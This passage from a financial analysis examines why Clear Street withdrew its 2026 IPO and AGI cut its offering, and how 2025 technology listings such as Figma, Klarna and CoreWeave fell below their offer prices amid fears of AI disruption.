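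The figures are consistent. A valuation of $11.8 billion at $44 a share implies 268 million shares, and $7.2 billion at $28 implies 257 million. The difference of 11 million is almost exactly the number of new shares Clear Street cut from the deal. *Clear Street launches IPO roadshow after strong revenue growth* (Jakubowski, 2026) gives another estimate of more than $12.7 billion, close to the fully diluted value at $40, the bottom of the first range. On either basis, the valuation fell by a little under 40%. Comparing the $13.3 billion with the $7.2 billion would overstate the fall, at 46%.

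### BlackRock's share of the deal

BlackRock's $200 million was 20% of the original offering at the midpoint. That amount stayed the same when the deal shrank to $351 million, so BlackRock's share rose to 57%, as reported in Renaissance Capital's *Capital markets platform Clear Street Group slashes proposed deal size by 65%* (2026).

The amount of stock that other investors had to buy fell 81%, from $800 million on the first terms to $151 million on the new ones. That was a much larger percentage cut than for the deal as a whole. Fourteen banks were managing the sale, and the company was worth about $7 billion even at the reduced price.

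The other orders may have exceeded $151 million, because a company may also choose to sell fewer shares when the price is low. If Clear Street had cut only the price and still sold all 23.8 million shares, it would have raised $643 million at the new midpoint. The lower price therefore accounts for $357 million of the lost proceeds, and the smaller number of shares for $292 million. Some of the $292 million may reflect the owners' reluctance to sell more of the company at $27. But Clear Street then failed to complete even the smaller sale, which suggests it could not find $151 million of dependable orders at a price it would accept.

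A cornerstone investor that takes 20% of a deal usually reassures other buyers. But if BlackRock had bought the full 57% it indicated, other investors would have held only about 5.6 million shares, or 2% of the company. A fund with a large position would have struggled to sell it later without pushing the price down. BlackRock also had not committed to buying, so the deal could have collapsed if BlackRock changed its mind.

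### Why investors objected

Bhandari, who reported the withdrawal for Reuters, wrote that worries about AI disruption had spilled over into new listings. The timing fits, since large brokers and wealth managers had fallen by up to 9% two days before Clear Street was due to price. But the tax-planning tool that set off that fall could not do Clear Street's work of lending to hedge funds and guaranteeing their trades. Kat Liu, a vice president at the research firm IPOX, told Bhandari that Clear Street was not an AI or fast-growing software company but suffered from poor sentiment toward its sector.

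A more serious argument is that AI could weaken Clear Street's selling point, which was that its software was newer than that of the big banks. If AI makes it cheap to rewrite old systems, that lead will be worth less. Smith, of Renaissance Capital, wrote that investors in technology and fintech companies were weighing the risk that competitors would use AI to catch up.

Even so, the fall in brokers' shares was too small to explain the cut. A 9% fall would take Clear Street's $42 midpoint to about $38. If buyers also raised the discount they wanted from 15% to 25%, as in the Harbor example, the price would drop to about $34, still above the $27 Clear Street was asking.

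Falling crypto prices hurt Clear Street more directly than they hurt most brokers. It had become a prominent underwriter for digital asset treasury companies, which sell shares and other securities to buy cryptocurrency. Its clients included Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-buying company, and Trump Media, according to DL News' *Strategy underwriter Clear Street plans to go public next year*. When crypto prices fall, such companies find it harder to raise money, and their underwriters lose fees. IPO Candy had raised the treasury business as a problem before the cut. In *Prime Broker Pulls IPO After 40% Valuation Cut* (Chmiel, 2026), Lukas Muehlbauer, a research associate at IPOX, cited both AI and crypto as causes. It is unclear how much of Clear Street's revenue came from treasury deals, which makes the company harder to value.

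Smith also mentioned a relatively weak fourth quarter. Subtracting Clear Street's nine-month results from its full-year 2025 estimates, both available through Quartr, gives rough figures for that quarter.

| | Average quarter, January–September 2025 | Fourth quarter (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | $261m | $258m–$278m |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $121m | $97m–$121m |
| Average client balances earning interest | $13bn | about $18bn–$19bn |
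| Average daily trading volume (shares and contracts) | 589m | about 720m |

Fourth-quarter revenue was still 60% to 72% higher than a year earlier, but revenue had grown 160% in the first nine months. If it rose steadily through those months, it fell between the third quarter and the fourth. Customers were borrowing and trading more, so the weakness probably had another cause, possibly lower investment banking fees or thinner margins on lending. If lower fees were a cause, the crypto problem and the weak quarter would be partly the same problem.

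Volatile markets should have helped Clear Street's case, because hedge funds trade more when prices swing, so the selloff could raise its commissions. Basil described 2025 as a boom year for prime brokers as the largest funds made strong returns from volatility, and Biswas and Basil (2026), in *Clear Street reveals revenue surge in US IPO filing*, called the year a windfall for Wall Street's trading desks. But a prolonged fall in prices also leads funds to borrow less, and it closes the market for the share sales that Clear Street's bankers arrange. A buyer who regards 2025 as a windfall will also pay a lower multiple of that year's profit.

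That made the first price hard to justify. At the original midpoint, Clear Street's fully diluted value was about 28 times its estimated adjusted EBITDA for 2025. IPO Candy put larger listed companies such as Schwab, Robinhood and Interactive Brokers at 20 to 30 times. IPO buyers normally expect a discount, but Clear Street was asking for a valuation near the top of that range despite its short record, slowing growth and lack of an obvious peer. It probably did so because the company and its new investors did not want to undercut the $12 billion private round from a few weeks earlier.

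Clear Street's ambitious first price explains why it had to cut, but not why the sale failed afterward. At $27 the multiple was about 17, below its peers' range. If price had been the only objection, some of the investors who refused at $42 should have come back.

### How a cut can drive buyers away

A company can still complete an IPO after cutting the price. AGI had cut its offering two days before Clear Street did, and it still sold its shares. But Clear Street's cut was unusually deep and came on the day of pricing.

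Fund managers cannot see one another's orders, so a price cut gives them information about what other investors think. Suppose a manager's own research values Clear Street at $35 a share. If the fund wants a 15% discount, it would pay up to $29.75, so $27 looks cheap. But the cut also shows that many other funds read the same prospectus and declined to buy at the original price. If the manager concludes that those funds value the stock at about $25, and gives that figure the same weight as the fund's own research, the estimate falls to $30. The most the fund will pay is then $25.50, which is below the new range, so the cut has lost Clear Street an order it was counting on.

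The late timing makes this worse. A fund with only an afternoon to decide has little time to call the company, rebuild its forecasts and find out whether other investors know something it missed, so declining is safer. Investors who plan to sell quickly also have to consider who will buy from them the next morning. They had little fear of missing out in February because, according to Smith, half of the companies that had listed in 2026 were trading below their offer prices.

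Clear Street could have tried a third price, but Liu told Bhandari that if demand was missing even at a severe discount, forcing the deal through would have risked "the stigma of a 'failed' IPO". A listing would also have put a daily public price on the stakes of investors who had just bought in at a $12 billion valuation. The revised terms already implied a loss of about 40% for them, if the two valuations count shares in the same way.

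### After the withdrawal

Clear Street said on February 23 that it would relaunch the IPO, but gave no date. In March it left the SEC's reporting system by filing forms that cancelled its planned stock exchange listing and suspended its duty to publish regular reports. Liftoff, by contrast, submitted a new filing on the day it withdrew the old one.

At the same time, Clear Street announced that it had agreed to buy Boom Securities, a Hong Kong online broker with $2.2 billion of customer assets. It expected to complete the purchase in mid-2026. It also hired John Deters, a former strategy chief at the exchange operator Cboe, to look for further deals. Clear Street had said it would use some of the IPO money for acquisitions, but it continued to expand even though the IPO failed.

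Leadership changes followed on May 18. Ed Tilly, the chief executive and a former head of Cboe, was to step down on June 1, and Cohen, the co-founder and executive chairman, would replace him. Bloomberg Law's *Clear Street CEO Exits, Firm Cuts Jobs After Scrapped IPO* (2026) reported that the company was also cutting more than 50 jobs and connected the changes to the abandoned listing. Clear Street presented Tilly's departure as a return to retirement after two busy years and did not mention the IPO. Both accounts may be true. Tilly kept a seat on the board, but if Clear Street had still expected to list soon, it would have had a reason to keep a chief executive who had run a public company.

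The job cuts affected at least 6% of the 773 people Clear Street employed at the start of the year. But by the end of July it had 830 employees, so it must have added more than 100 people through hiring or acquisitions over those seven months. It had also launched a trading app for individuals, expanded its crypto trading and formed a partnership with Kalshi, a market where people bet on the outcome of events. The crypto expansion is a little surprising, because crypto exposure was one of investors' objections in February.

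In August, Clear Street began offering customers access to shares in companies before they list, according to Traders Magazine's *Clear Street Private Markets Launches Pre-IPO Access* (2026). Clear Street itself remains private and no longer has to publish the accounts that would show whether the volatile markets of early 2026 increased its profits.

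## AGI: sold at a reduced price

AGI Inc cut its offering by 65% on February 10, two days before Clear Street made a cut of the same size, and sold its shares that night. AGI is the parent of Agibank, a Brazilian bank that lends mainly to pensioners and workers. Its name comes from Agiplan, a business Marciano Testa founded in 1999 while at college, not from artificial general intelligence. AI fears probably affected AGI less than they affected Liftoff or Clear Street. The weak trading of another Brazilian listing and AGI's troubles with the country's social security agency explain more of the cut.

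### Loans repaid from benefits

Agibank's main product is a loan repaid from the borrower's social security benefit. The INSS, the agency that pays the benefits, deducts each installment before paying the borrower, which lowers the bank's risk of missed payments. Agibank makes similar loans to employees, who repay them from their wages.

Many of AGI's customers are not used to banking on a phone, so the bank has branches as well as an app. In September 2025 it had 6.4 million active clients and 1,101 branches, which handle no cash or paper, according to Renaissance Capital's *Brazilian consumer bank AGI sets terms for $720 million US IPO* (2026). AGI estimated that its 2025 revenue grew about 45% to at least R$10.55 billion ($2.03 billion) and that its after-tax profit was a little over R$1.04 billion ($200 million).

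The deductions make Agibank dependent on the INSS, which suspended it from the program twice in 2025. The agency cited breaches of contract, irregularities and certain business practices. The government lifted the most recent suspension on January 12, 2026, after the bank agreed to accept closer oversight and pay R$1 million, according to IFR's *AGI raises US$240m in downsized float* (2026). AGI announced the terms of its IPO 17 days later.

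### What changed in the deal

AGI first offered 43.6 million shares at $15 to $18 each. On February 10 it reduced the offering to 20 million shares at $12 to $13, and it then sold them at $12.

| | Terms of January 29 | Terms of February 10 | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15–$18 | $12–$13 | $12 |
| Shares | 43.6m | 20m | 20m |
| Deal size (midpoint, then actual) | $720m | $250m | $240m |
| Market value (midpoint, then actual) | $3.0bn | $2.0bn | $1.92bn |
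| Market value divided by 2025 net income (calculated) | 15 | 10 | 9.5 |

AGI raised $480 million less than it had planned at the midpoint of its price range. The lower price accounts for about $196 million of the shortfall, and the smaller number of shares for about $283 million. Selling all 43.6 million shares at $12 would have given new investors about 24% of AGI. The smaller sale gave them 12.5%, so the existing owners gave up less of the company at a price they disliked.

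The Paypers (2026) reported that existing shareholders decided not to sell at the lower valuation, which left only new shares in the deal. The shares they held back were probably those in the over-allotment option, which changed from all secondary shares to all primary, according to Renaissance Capital's *Agibank slashes deal size by 65% ahead of pricing* (2026). The main offering seems to have consisted of new shares from the start. AGI's market values imply about 183 million shares after the sale on the first terms and 160 million on the second, a drop close to the 23.6 million shares AGI removed from the offering. The total would have fallen by less if existing owners had planned to supply many of those shares.

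The IPO also valued AGI's existing business slightly below its last private funding round, after a year in which revenue grew by almost half. Lumina Capital Management, a Brazilian investment firm, had invested R$400 million in late 2024 at a valuation of R$9.3 billion. IFR put the IPO valuation just above that, but the IPO figure includes the $240 million AGI raised in the offering. Without that money, the existing shares were worth $1.68 billion, or about R$8.7 billion.

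The reduced offering no longer met the definition of a "qualified IPO" in Lumina's agreement with AGI, so Lumina kept its board seat and its say over corporate governance.

### Twenty-five investors

AGI's banks placed more than 90% of the shares with 25 investors, according to IFR. Most were long-only funds, which do not bet on falling prices. A senior banker who works on Latin American share sales told IFR that "you don't cut the price and size unless you have a sure thing." The banks probably had most of these orders before AGI published the new terms.

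That would help explain why AGI completed its sale and Clear Street did not, even though both made their cuts on the day of pricing. AGI also lowered the midpoint of its price range by only 24%, compared with Clear Street's 36%. In American Banker's *Brazil fintech Agibank scales back IPO before US debut*, Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said AGI may have prioritized the certainty of a deal over the price.

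Selling to so few buyers can cause problems later. The 25 investors received more than 18 million shares, so everyone else received fewer than 2 million, worth less than $24 million at the offer price. If the large holders keep their shares, few change hands each day. Funds then struggle to trade large positions without moving the price, a problem Clear Street's reduced deal would also have had. Brokers earn little from a stock that rarely trades, so they have less reason to pay analysts to follow it, and fewer new investors hear about it. The banker who spoke to IFR feared that AGI would be "orphaned" in this way.

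AGI's existing owners still held about 140 million shares after the IPO, seven for every share sold in it. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX told The Paypers that future sales of these shares could push the price down. If the owners agreed to the usual 180-day lock-up, they have been free to sell since about August 9.

The shares opened at $11 on February 11, American Banker reported. The stock recovered during the day. IFR put the first-day return at −2.3%, which implies a close of about $11.72. Later prices come from Stock Analysis' *AGI Inc (AGBK)* for May, Earnings Whispers' *AGBK Agi Inc* for August, and Morningstar's *AGI Inc Class A (AGBK)* for mid-October.

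| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change from the $12 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, opening trade | $11.00 | −8% |
| February 11, close | about $11.72 | −2% |
| Late that week | $10.36 | −14% |
| May 20 | $7.01 | −42% |
| Mid-August | $6.14 | −49% |
| About October 12 | $7.59 | −37% |
| October 26, during trading | below $5 | about −60% |

On October 26 the stock fell by about a third from its previous close of $7.58, according to *AGI (NYSE:AGBK) Hits New 12-Month Low* (Byerly, 2026). The exact price is uncertain because Byerly lists a last trade of $4.83, below the stated low of $4.91. Byerly gives no reason for the fall but reports that only about 316,000 shares traded, less than 2% of the number sold in the IPO. Such a large move on so little trading is consistent with the banker's warning.

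### PicPay, Brazil and AI

PicPay, a banking app controlled by Brazil's Batista family, raised $434 million in New York in late January. It was the first Brazilian company to go public in more than four years, according to Cardoso, Romani and Basil (2026), in *Brazilian fintech Agibank raises $240 million in scaled-back US IPO*. PicPay priced near the top of its range, and its shares ended their first day flat. By the close on February 10, the day AGI priced its IPO, PicPay's shares were 20.2% below their offer price, according to Renaissance Capital's *Brazilian consumer bank AGI prices US IPO at $12, the low* (2026).

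This was the most recent evidence AGI's buyers had of what US investors would pay for a Brazilian lender with an app. If AGI's value had fallen by the same 20%, its $16.50 midpoint would have become $13.20, which accounts for $3.30 of the $4.50 difference between the first midpoint and the final price. A somewhat larger discount would account for the other $1.20. If buyers had originally wanted 15% off the estimated value of the shares, as in the Harbor example, they would have had to ask for about 23%.

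André Thiollier, a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, told American Banker that shares often drop after an IPO as early buyers sell, and that PicPay's fall did not especially worry him. He gave more weight to general caution among investors, particularly toward a company that depends on a single country. Post-IPO falls are common, but investors had few other new Brazilian listings to compare with AGI. A fund that had just lost a fifth of its investment in PicPay had good reason to ask AGI for a lower price.

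The suspensions are a less likely cause of the cut than PicPay's fall, which was new information. Investors already knew about the suspensions when AGI set its first price range. The suspensions may still have hurt the offering if fund managers took them more seriously than the banks had expected. AGI was also harder to value because it had regained access to its main market only weeks earlier, which would support a larger discount.

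Investors might have feared that AI would damage Agibank itself, but there was little basis for this. A startup with a good model would still need deposits, a banking license and permission from the INSS to collect repayments from benefits. Pensions would also continue even if AI replaced office workers. AI might help rivals judge borrowers better, but Agibank uses it for the same purpose.

The other possibility is that AI fears pushed down PicPay's shares, and that their fall then hurt AGI's offering. The timing is consistent with this, since PicPay's shares fell during the same two weeks as software shares, and AGI cut its price the day US wealth managers tumbled. Yang described a choppy market for fintech listings in which investors cared more about valuation and near-term results than about growth stories. The February selloff may have contributed to that mood. But Renaissance Capital,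 Cardoso and colleagues, and American Banker all reported AGI's reduced offering without mentioning AI.

AGI's later share price also points to causes in Brazil. The US IPO market had largely recovered by the time Liftoff listed in June, but AGI was trading at about $7 in late May and had fallen further by August. If fear of AI had been the main reason the stock was low, it should have recovered at least partly in those months.

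### Selling compared with waiting

AGI's business weakened after the IPO, mainly because the suspensions and other rule changes had interrupted new lending in the second half of 2025. A loan earns interest over several years, so a gap in lending reduces income for many months afterward. On the August call transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Agi Inc Earnings Call*, Testa blamed this delayed effect for below-normal results in the second and third quarters.

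AGI's net income was R$200.3 million in the second quarter, up 7.4% from the first, according to Quartr's *AGI (AGBK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That puts profit for the first half of 2026 at about R$387 million, roughly a quarter below the average half-year of 2025. The second-quarter increase came from a tax benefit, as profit before tax fell 47% from the previous quarter, to R$115 million. The bank's finance chief, Marcello Dubeux, attributed part of that benefit to IPO cash that AGI held in offshore investments.

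Dubeux called the fall in pre-tax profit temporary. The bank was growing quickly again, and it has to set aside money for expected losses and pay to sign up customers before their loans earn much. It had added more than 600,000 clients in the quarter, and loans more than 90 days overdue had fallen to 3.3% of the total. High Brazilian interest rates were also narrowing the gap between what the bank earned on loans and what it paid for funding. Dubeux had expected the central bank's benchmark rate to be at least one percentage point lower by then. Management expected profits to improve in the second half of 2026 and recover fully in 2027.

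Liftoff gained from waiting largely because its profits grew between its two attempts, whereas AGI's fell. At the earnings multiple investors paid in February, AGI's annualized first-half profit would have supported a price of about $8.90 a share. Twenty million shares at that price would have raised $178 million, $62 million less than AGI received. At the May market price of $7.01, they would have raised $140 million. This second comparison probably overstates the benefit of selling early, because the small number of shares in circulation and the owners' large holdings may have lowered the market price, and AGI would have had neither problem if it had stayed private.

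Waiting longer might have worked out better if profits recover in 2027 and investors again accept a valuation close to what AGI first sought. But AGI had already waited almost eight years to go public after abandoning a planned Brazilian listing in 2018, a volatile election year.

The money also strengthened the bank. Agibank reported that the rating agency Fitch raised its credit rating in July from AA- to AA on the scale for Brazilian borrowers, and listed the capital from the IPO among its reasons. Debt investors remained willing to finance the bank. Agibank (2026) announced in early October that it had raised R$2.1 billion through a fund backed by its loans.

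AGI may not have needed the capital in February. Its loan book grew by only about R$2.4 billion in the first half of the year, to R$37.1 billion, and much of the IPO money was apparently still invested offshore in the summer. AGI could probably have managed without the money for several months, but with slower growth or a weaker credit rating.

The gain from selling early came at the IPO investors' expense. Shares they bought for $240 million were worth about $123 million in mid-August. AGI's managers could judge better than these investors how long the lending gap would reduce profits, although the shares that the existing owners kept also lost value. If AGI wants to sell more stock, it will probably have to approach some of the same 25 investors, who may ask for a larger discount.

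## Recent technology listings that fell below their offer prices

By late February 2026, three-quarters of the technology companies that had gone public in the United States in 2025 were trading below their offer prices. This mattered for Liftoff, Clear Street and AGI because they needed orders from the kind of fund managers who had bought those earlier listings. Many of the shares had fallen below their offer prices before the end of 2025, for reasons that varied by company, although press reports blamed the losses on AI. The February selloff then made the losses much worse.

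### Why the counts disagree

The three-quarters figure comes from the data company Dealogic. *AI IPO Fever Dreams Spoiled By Persistent Wall Street Selloff* (Low, 2026) reproduces the *Wall Street Journal* article that reported it. Dealogic looked at offerings of at least $50 million and found that the 2025 technology listings had fallen an average of 18% from their offer prices by the close on February 24.

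Other figures from the same winter look much better. On February 22, Smith wrote that 2026 IPOs of at least $50 million had returned an average of 15%. Renaissance Capital (2026), Smith's firm, put the average return for February's 13 IPOs at 22% and said two biotechnology companies had lifted it. S&P Global's *2025 US IPO Performance Starts with a Roar* (2026) found that shares of technology companies listed in 2025 had gained 36% by the end of December. But Richter (2025), in *IPO Bloodletting after “Pop” in 2025*, found that 14 of the year's 20 largest listings were below their offer prices on December 26.

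| Source | Listings counted | Date of prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter | 20 largest of 2025, all sectors | December 26 | 70% below offer |
| S&P Global | 2025, all sectors, weighted by size | End of December | Average +10.7% |
| S&P Global | 2025, technology, weighted by size | End of December | Average +36% |
| Dealogic, in Low | 2025, technology, at least $50m | February 24 | 75% below offer, average −18% |
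| Smith | 2026, all sectors, at least $50m | About February 20 | Average +15% |
| Renaissance Capital | February 2026, all sectors | End of February | Average +22% |

These results can all be correct, because they cover different companies on different dates. S&P Global's figures stop before the selloff. They also weight each company by the amount it raised, so one that raised $1.5 billion counts 15 times as much as one that raised $100 million. Dealogic's average seems to count every company equally.

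Counts of technology listings differ by source. Pau (2025) reported in The Information that Dealogic counted 51 in 2025, which raised $16.8 billion. Ritter counts 31, partly because he leaves out very cheap shares and certain foreign listings. His 31 raised more, $21.9 billion, so he probably classifies some large companies as technology that Dealogic puts in other sectors.

Eight invented listings show how much these choices can change an average.

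| Company | Business | Money raised | Change from offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI data centers | $1,500m | +80% |
| B | Software | $400m | −40% |
| C | Software | $300m | −50% |
| D | Software | $200m | −30% |
| E | Software | $40m | −70% |
| F | Biotechnology | $300m | +60% |
| G | Power equipment | $250m | +40% |
| H | Food | $30m | −20% |

The eight companies have fallen by an average of 4%. Without E and H, which raised less than $50 million, the other six have gained an average of 10%. Four of those six are technology companies (A to D). Three of the four are below their offer prices, and their average loss is 10%. Weighted by the money raised, the four have an average gain of 35%, because A raised more than the other three combined. Without A, the average is a loss of 40%.

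Real averages are just as sensitive to a few large winners. At the late-February prices given by SaaStr (2026), a website for software founders, nine companies that had listed in 2025 were down an average of 2% from their offer prices. Without CoreWeave and Circle, the two biggest winners, the average fall was 35%. ION Analytics' *Figma’s standout debut an aberration* (2025) reported a similar gap in the summer of 2025, when large IPOs were up 39% on a weighted average but only 5% without Figma, Circle and CoreWeave.

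### Figma

Figma makes software that teams use to design apps and websites together. Adobe planned to buy it for $20 billion in 2022, but antitrust regulators objected. Figma went public instead in July 2025. Demand was so strong that its banks raised the price range from $25–$28 to $30–$32 and then set the offer price at $33. That price valued the company at $19.3 billion on a fully diluted basis, according to Axios' *Figma raises $1.2 billion, creating new playbook for summer IPO* (2025).

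Figma (2025) announced a sale of 36.9 million shares, worth $1.2 billion. About two-thirds were secondary shares, so the company received $412 million. Richter ranks listings by the money the company receives, so Figma narrowly misses his top 20 despite being one of the year's best-known IPOs.

Figma's shares closed their first day 250% above the offer price. Much of the rise was due to scarcity, since less than 9% of the company's stock was available to trade. Investors traded 64.4 million shares that day, about one and a half times the number sold in the offering, according to ION Analytics. At the closing price, the company was worth about $56 billion, or 41 times the revenue it later forecast for 2026.

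| Date | Share price | Change from the $33 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2025, high | $142.92 | +333% |
| July 31, close | $115.50 | +250% |
| August 4 | about $89 | +168% |
| December 26 | $38.54 | +17% |
| About February 6, 2026 | about $22 | −32% |
| Late February | about $26 | −21% |
| November 5, during trading | $18.73 | −43% |

Figma's shares lost about $90 between their first close and late February, but $77 of that loss came by December 26, before the February selloff. Fear of AI may account for some of the earlier decline. The *Journal* reported that enthusiasm for Figma had faded because investors feared AI would make it easier to create apps and web pages. But people who paid three or four times the offer price for scarce shares would probably have lost money even without that fear.

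The selloff pushed Figma below its offer price. The shares fell 42% between December 26 and the first week of February, when IFR's *‘Software-mageddon’ underlines the K-shaped environment for tech bankers* (2026) put them 32% below the IPO price. Investors had a more specific reason to worry about Figma than about Liftoff, because an AI model that builds a working app from a written description can do some of the work that people do in Figma.

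Figma's results gave no sign that customers were leaving. On February 18 it reported fourth-quarter revenue of $303.8 million, up 40% from a year earlier, after 38% growth in the third quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts had expected $293 million. Customers who paid Figma more than $10,000 a year were spending 36% more than a year earlier, according to Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026). The shares rose more than 14% after hours, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

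Growth then accelerated, with second-quarter revenue up 48% from a year earlier to $370.1 million (Figma, 2026). *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (Williams, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $391.4 million. That was less than 6% above the second quarter, compared with average growth of 10% a quarter over the previous two quarters.

Figma's third-quarter results beat forecasts, but its shares fell 7% after hours (EconoTimes, *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%*, 2026). By the next afternoon, November 5, they were down 10% (24/7 Wall St., *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC*, 2026). The S&P 500 lost 3.9% that day in a slump centered on AI, chip and data center stocks (TMTPost, *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？*). The wider market probably explains some of Figma's fall on November 5, but not the drop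 the evening before.

Figma's AI features may be part of the problem. Customers pay for these features with credits, and in November Figma expanded access to them without raising its prices. Figma has to pay for the computing power behind each use, whereas an extra hour of ordinary design work adds very little expense. Investors had bought the IPO partly because of Figma's high margins. In the second quarter its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was still 84%. Jadeja (2026) reported in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* on November 28 that customers were spending far more on AI credits, but the shares were still sliding toward their lowest price in a year.

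Between late February and November 5, Figma's share price fell 28% while its quarterly revenue rose 29%, so investors were paying about 44% less for each dollar of revenue than they had just after the February panic. A decline this long suggests lasting doubts about how much Figma will earn in later years. The most obvious reasons are competition from AI and the cost of Figma's own AI features.

### Klarna, StubHub and Navan

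The table compares Figma with seven other 2025 listings on two dates, one before the selloff and one after the worst of it. The December prices come from Richter and the February prices from SaaStr.

| | Offer price | December 26, 2025 | Late February 2026 | Change between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figma | $33.00 | $38.54 (+17%) | $26 (−21%) | −33% |
| Klarna | $40.00 | $29.59 (−26%) | $13 (−68%) | −56% |
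| StubHub | $23.50 | $13.28 (−43%) | Below offer | – |
| Navan | $25.00 | $15.53 (−38%) | $10 (−60%) | −36% |
| Netskope | $19.00 | $18.29 (−4%) | $10.60 (−44%) | −42% |
| SailPoint | $23.00 | $21.15 (−8%) | $14 (−39%) | −34% |
| CoreWeave | $40.00 | $76.42 (+91%) | $89 (+123%) | +16% |
| Circle | $31.00 | $81.27 (+162%) | $62 (+100%) | −24% |

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, fell the most. It lost 27.8% in the week to February 20 after another disappointing quarter, according to Smith. Figma, which had also just published results, gained 15.8% that week, so investors were clearly responding to each company's results. SaaStr blamed Klarna's decline on the rising cost of bad loans and wrote that Klarna's attempt to present itself as an AI company had not convinced investors. Klarna's main troubles were in its lending business, though fear of AI may have added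 to the fall.

StubHub, a marketplace for event tickets, had already lost 43% by December 26, more than Klarna or Navan, and was still below its offer price on February 24. The February selloff cannot have caused the December loss, and a ticket marketplace is not an obvious target for an AI tool that does office work.

Navan, which manages business travel and expenses, went public in October 2025 at $25 a share, the midpoint of its price range. The shares fell 20% on the first day, which Smith called the worst debut for a sizable technology IPO in four years. He pointed out that Navan expected years of losses and had no close peers that investors could use to value it, a problem it shared with Clear Street. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) also cited doubts about Navan's near-term profit margins.

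Nearly two-thirds of Navan's loss as of late February had occurred by December 26. Analysts who recommended the stock had even cited its AI tools as part of its appeal. The selloff then cut the share price by another third.

Netskope and SailPoint are better evidence for the effect of AI fears. Both sell security software, and both traded close to their offer prices in December but about 40% below them by February. SaaStr reported that investors feared AI agents would change how companies buy and use security products, and Anthropic's code-scanning tool added to the worry. SailPoint also lost its chief executive that month, which may also have contributed to its decline.

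### CoreWeave and Circle

CoreWeave gained from the same trend that frightened software investors. It fills data centers with Nvidia chips and rents out the computing power, mostly for AI. The company struggled to find buyers for its March 2025 offering until Nvidia agreed to buy $250 million of the shares. The stock more than quadrupled by June, and it rose again in the weeks when software shares collapsed.

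Even so, CoreWeave was 52% below its June peak in late February. S&P Global found that new listings had begun to perform worse in mid-2025, as investors grew uneasy about the huge sums that technology companies were raising to build AI data centers. Investors worried then that AI would earn too little to justify its cost. In February 2026 they had almost the opposite worry, that AI would work well enough to replace other companies' products. Only the later worry gives a reason to sell Figma or Netskope.

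Circle issues a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of one dollar, and has little to do with AI. Its shares rose 168% on their first day in June 2025 and later reached $298.99, almost ten times the offer price. They then fell along with crypto prices but kept much of the gain because regulators and financial firms were coming to accept stablecoins, according to Advisor Perspectives. Between December and late February they lost another 24%, almost as much as Figma.

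### How new listings usually perform

Financial advisers often warn that IPOs do well at first and then lag the market, as Brianne Gardner, a wealth manager at Raymond James, did in *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic* (Johnson, 2026). If such falls are normal, they may need no special explanation.

Ritter's figures support the warning for people who buy after the first day, but not for those who get the offer price. His main sample covers 2,689 technology IPOs from 1980 to 2023, excluding the internet bubble of 1999 and 2000. Investors who bought at the offer price and held for three years earned an average of 73%, which was 26 percentage points more than the market. Those who bought at the first day's closing price earned 42%, 5 points less than the market.

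The record is much worse with the dot-com bubble included. Shares of venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1999 and 2024 lost an average of 13% in the three years after their first-day close. But about four in ten of the technology IPOs in that period were in 1999 and 2000, so the figure mainly reflects losses on shares bought during the bubble.

This history helps explain the losses of investors who paid $115 for Figma on its first day, but not those of fund managers who paid the offer price of $40 for Klarna or $25 for Navan. An average loss of 18% from the offer price is poor by past standards, and a lack of profits is not enough to explain it. In Ritter's main sample, unprofitable technology companies with yearly sales above $100 million, a group that would include Navan, returned an average of 72% from the offer price.

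The comparison is rough because Ritter measures returns over three years, while most of the 2025 companies had been public for less than one, and because a few enormous winners can lift a long-run average far above the typical result. Some of the 2025 listings may still recover, but something besides the usual pattern seems to have hurt this group.

Timing is one likely cause of the declines. Figma's first day of trading encouraged other companies to list, and StubHub, Klarna and Navan all went public in the next three months. Companies prefer to sell shares when investors are optimistic, and investors who buy at such times tend to overpay. Smith thought Navan would probably have done well if it had listed a few months earlier.

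The dates also limit how much of the damage AI fears can explain, because five of the eight companies in the table were already below their offer prices in December. Only Figma joined them by late February. The selloff mostly turned small losses into large ones. The seven companies with prices on both dates went from an average of 28% above the offer price to 1% below it. AI fears probably caused much of that drop, but Klarna's results and falling crypto prices also contributed.

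### Why old losses block new deals

A fund that put $10 million into each of the Figma, Klarna and Navan offerings and kept the shares would have had about $15 million of its $30 million left in late February. Putting the same amount into each of the CoreWeave and Circle offerings as well would have produced an overall gain of 15%. However, few funds could have bought equal amounts, because the banks decide how many shares each investor gets.

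Funds can lose money on IPOs even when the published average return is positive, because they may get fewer shares in the IPOs that rise. Suppose a fund orders $10 million of shares in each of two IPOs, one that will gain 30% and one that will lose 20%. Equal holdings would return 5%. But the first is in such demand that the fund receives only $2 million of it, while it receives its full order of the second. It makes $0.6 million on the first and loses $2 million on the second, a net loss of about 12% of the money it invested. A fund with this experience has reason to demand a bigger discount on the next IPO or not to order any shares.

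Recent listings also compete with new ones for investors' money. Some fund managers told the *Journal* that they would rather buy shares that had fallen in companies that were already public. In late February they could buy Figma shares for about $26 each, 21% less than its IPO investors had paid, after a quarter in which its revenue grew 40%. A software company planning an IPO had to look cheaper than Figma. Fund managers also told the paper that the fall in technology shares had made future revenue hard to estimate.

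When a recently listed company's shares fall, the next similar company to list also gets a lower price, as happened to AGI after PicPay's fall. The Financial Express' *Companies trim, delay IPOs in 2026 as volatility tests valuations* (2026), a Reuters report, listed peers' weak performance among the reasons companies were shrinking or delaying their offerings.

Buyers also became harder to persuade. Kennedy told CFO Brew that a software company now had to convince them that a startup with a few developers and Claude could not copy its product. Growth and customer numbers are not enough to show this, as Figma's investors had found.

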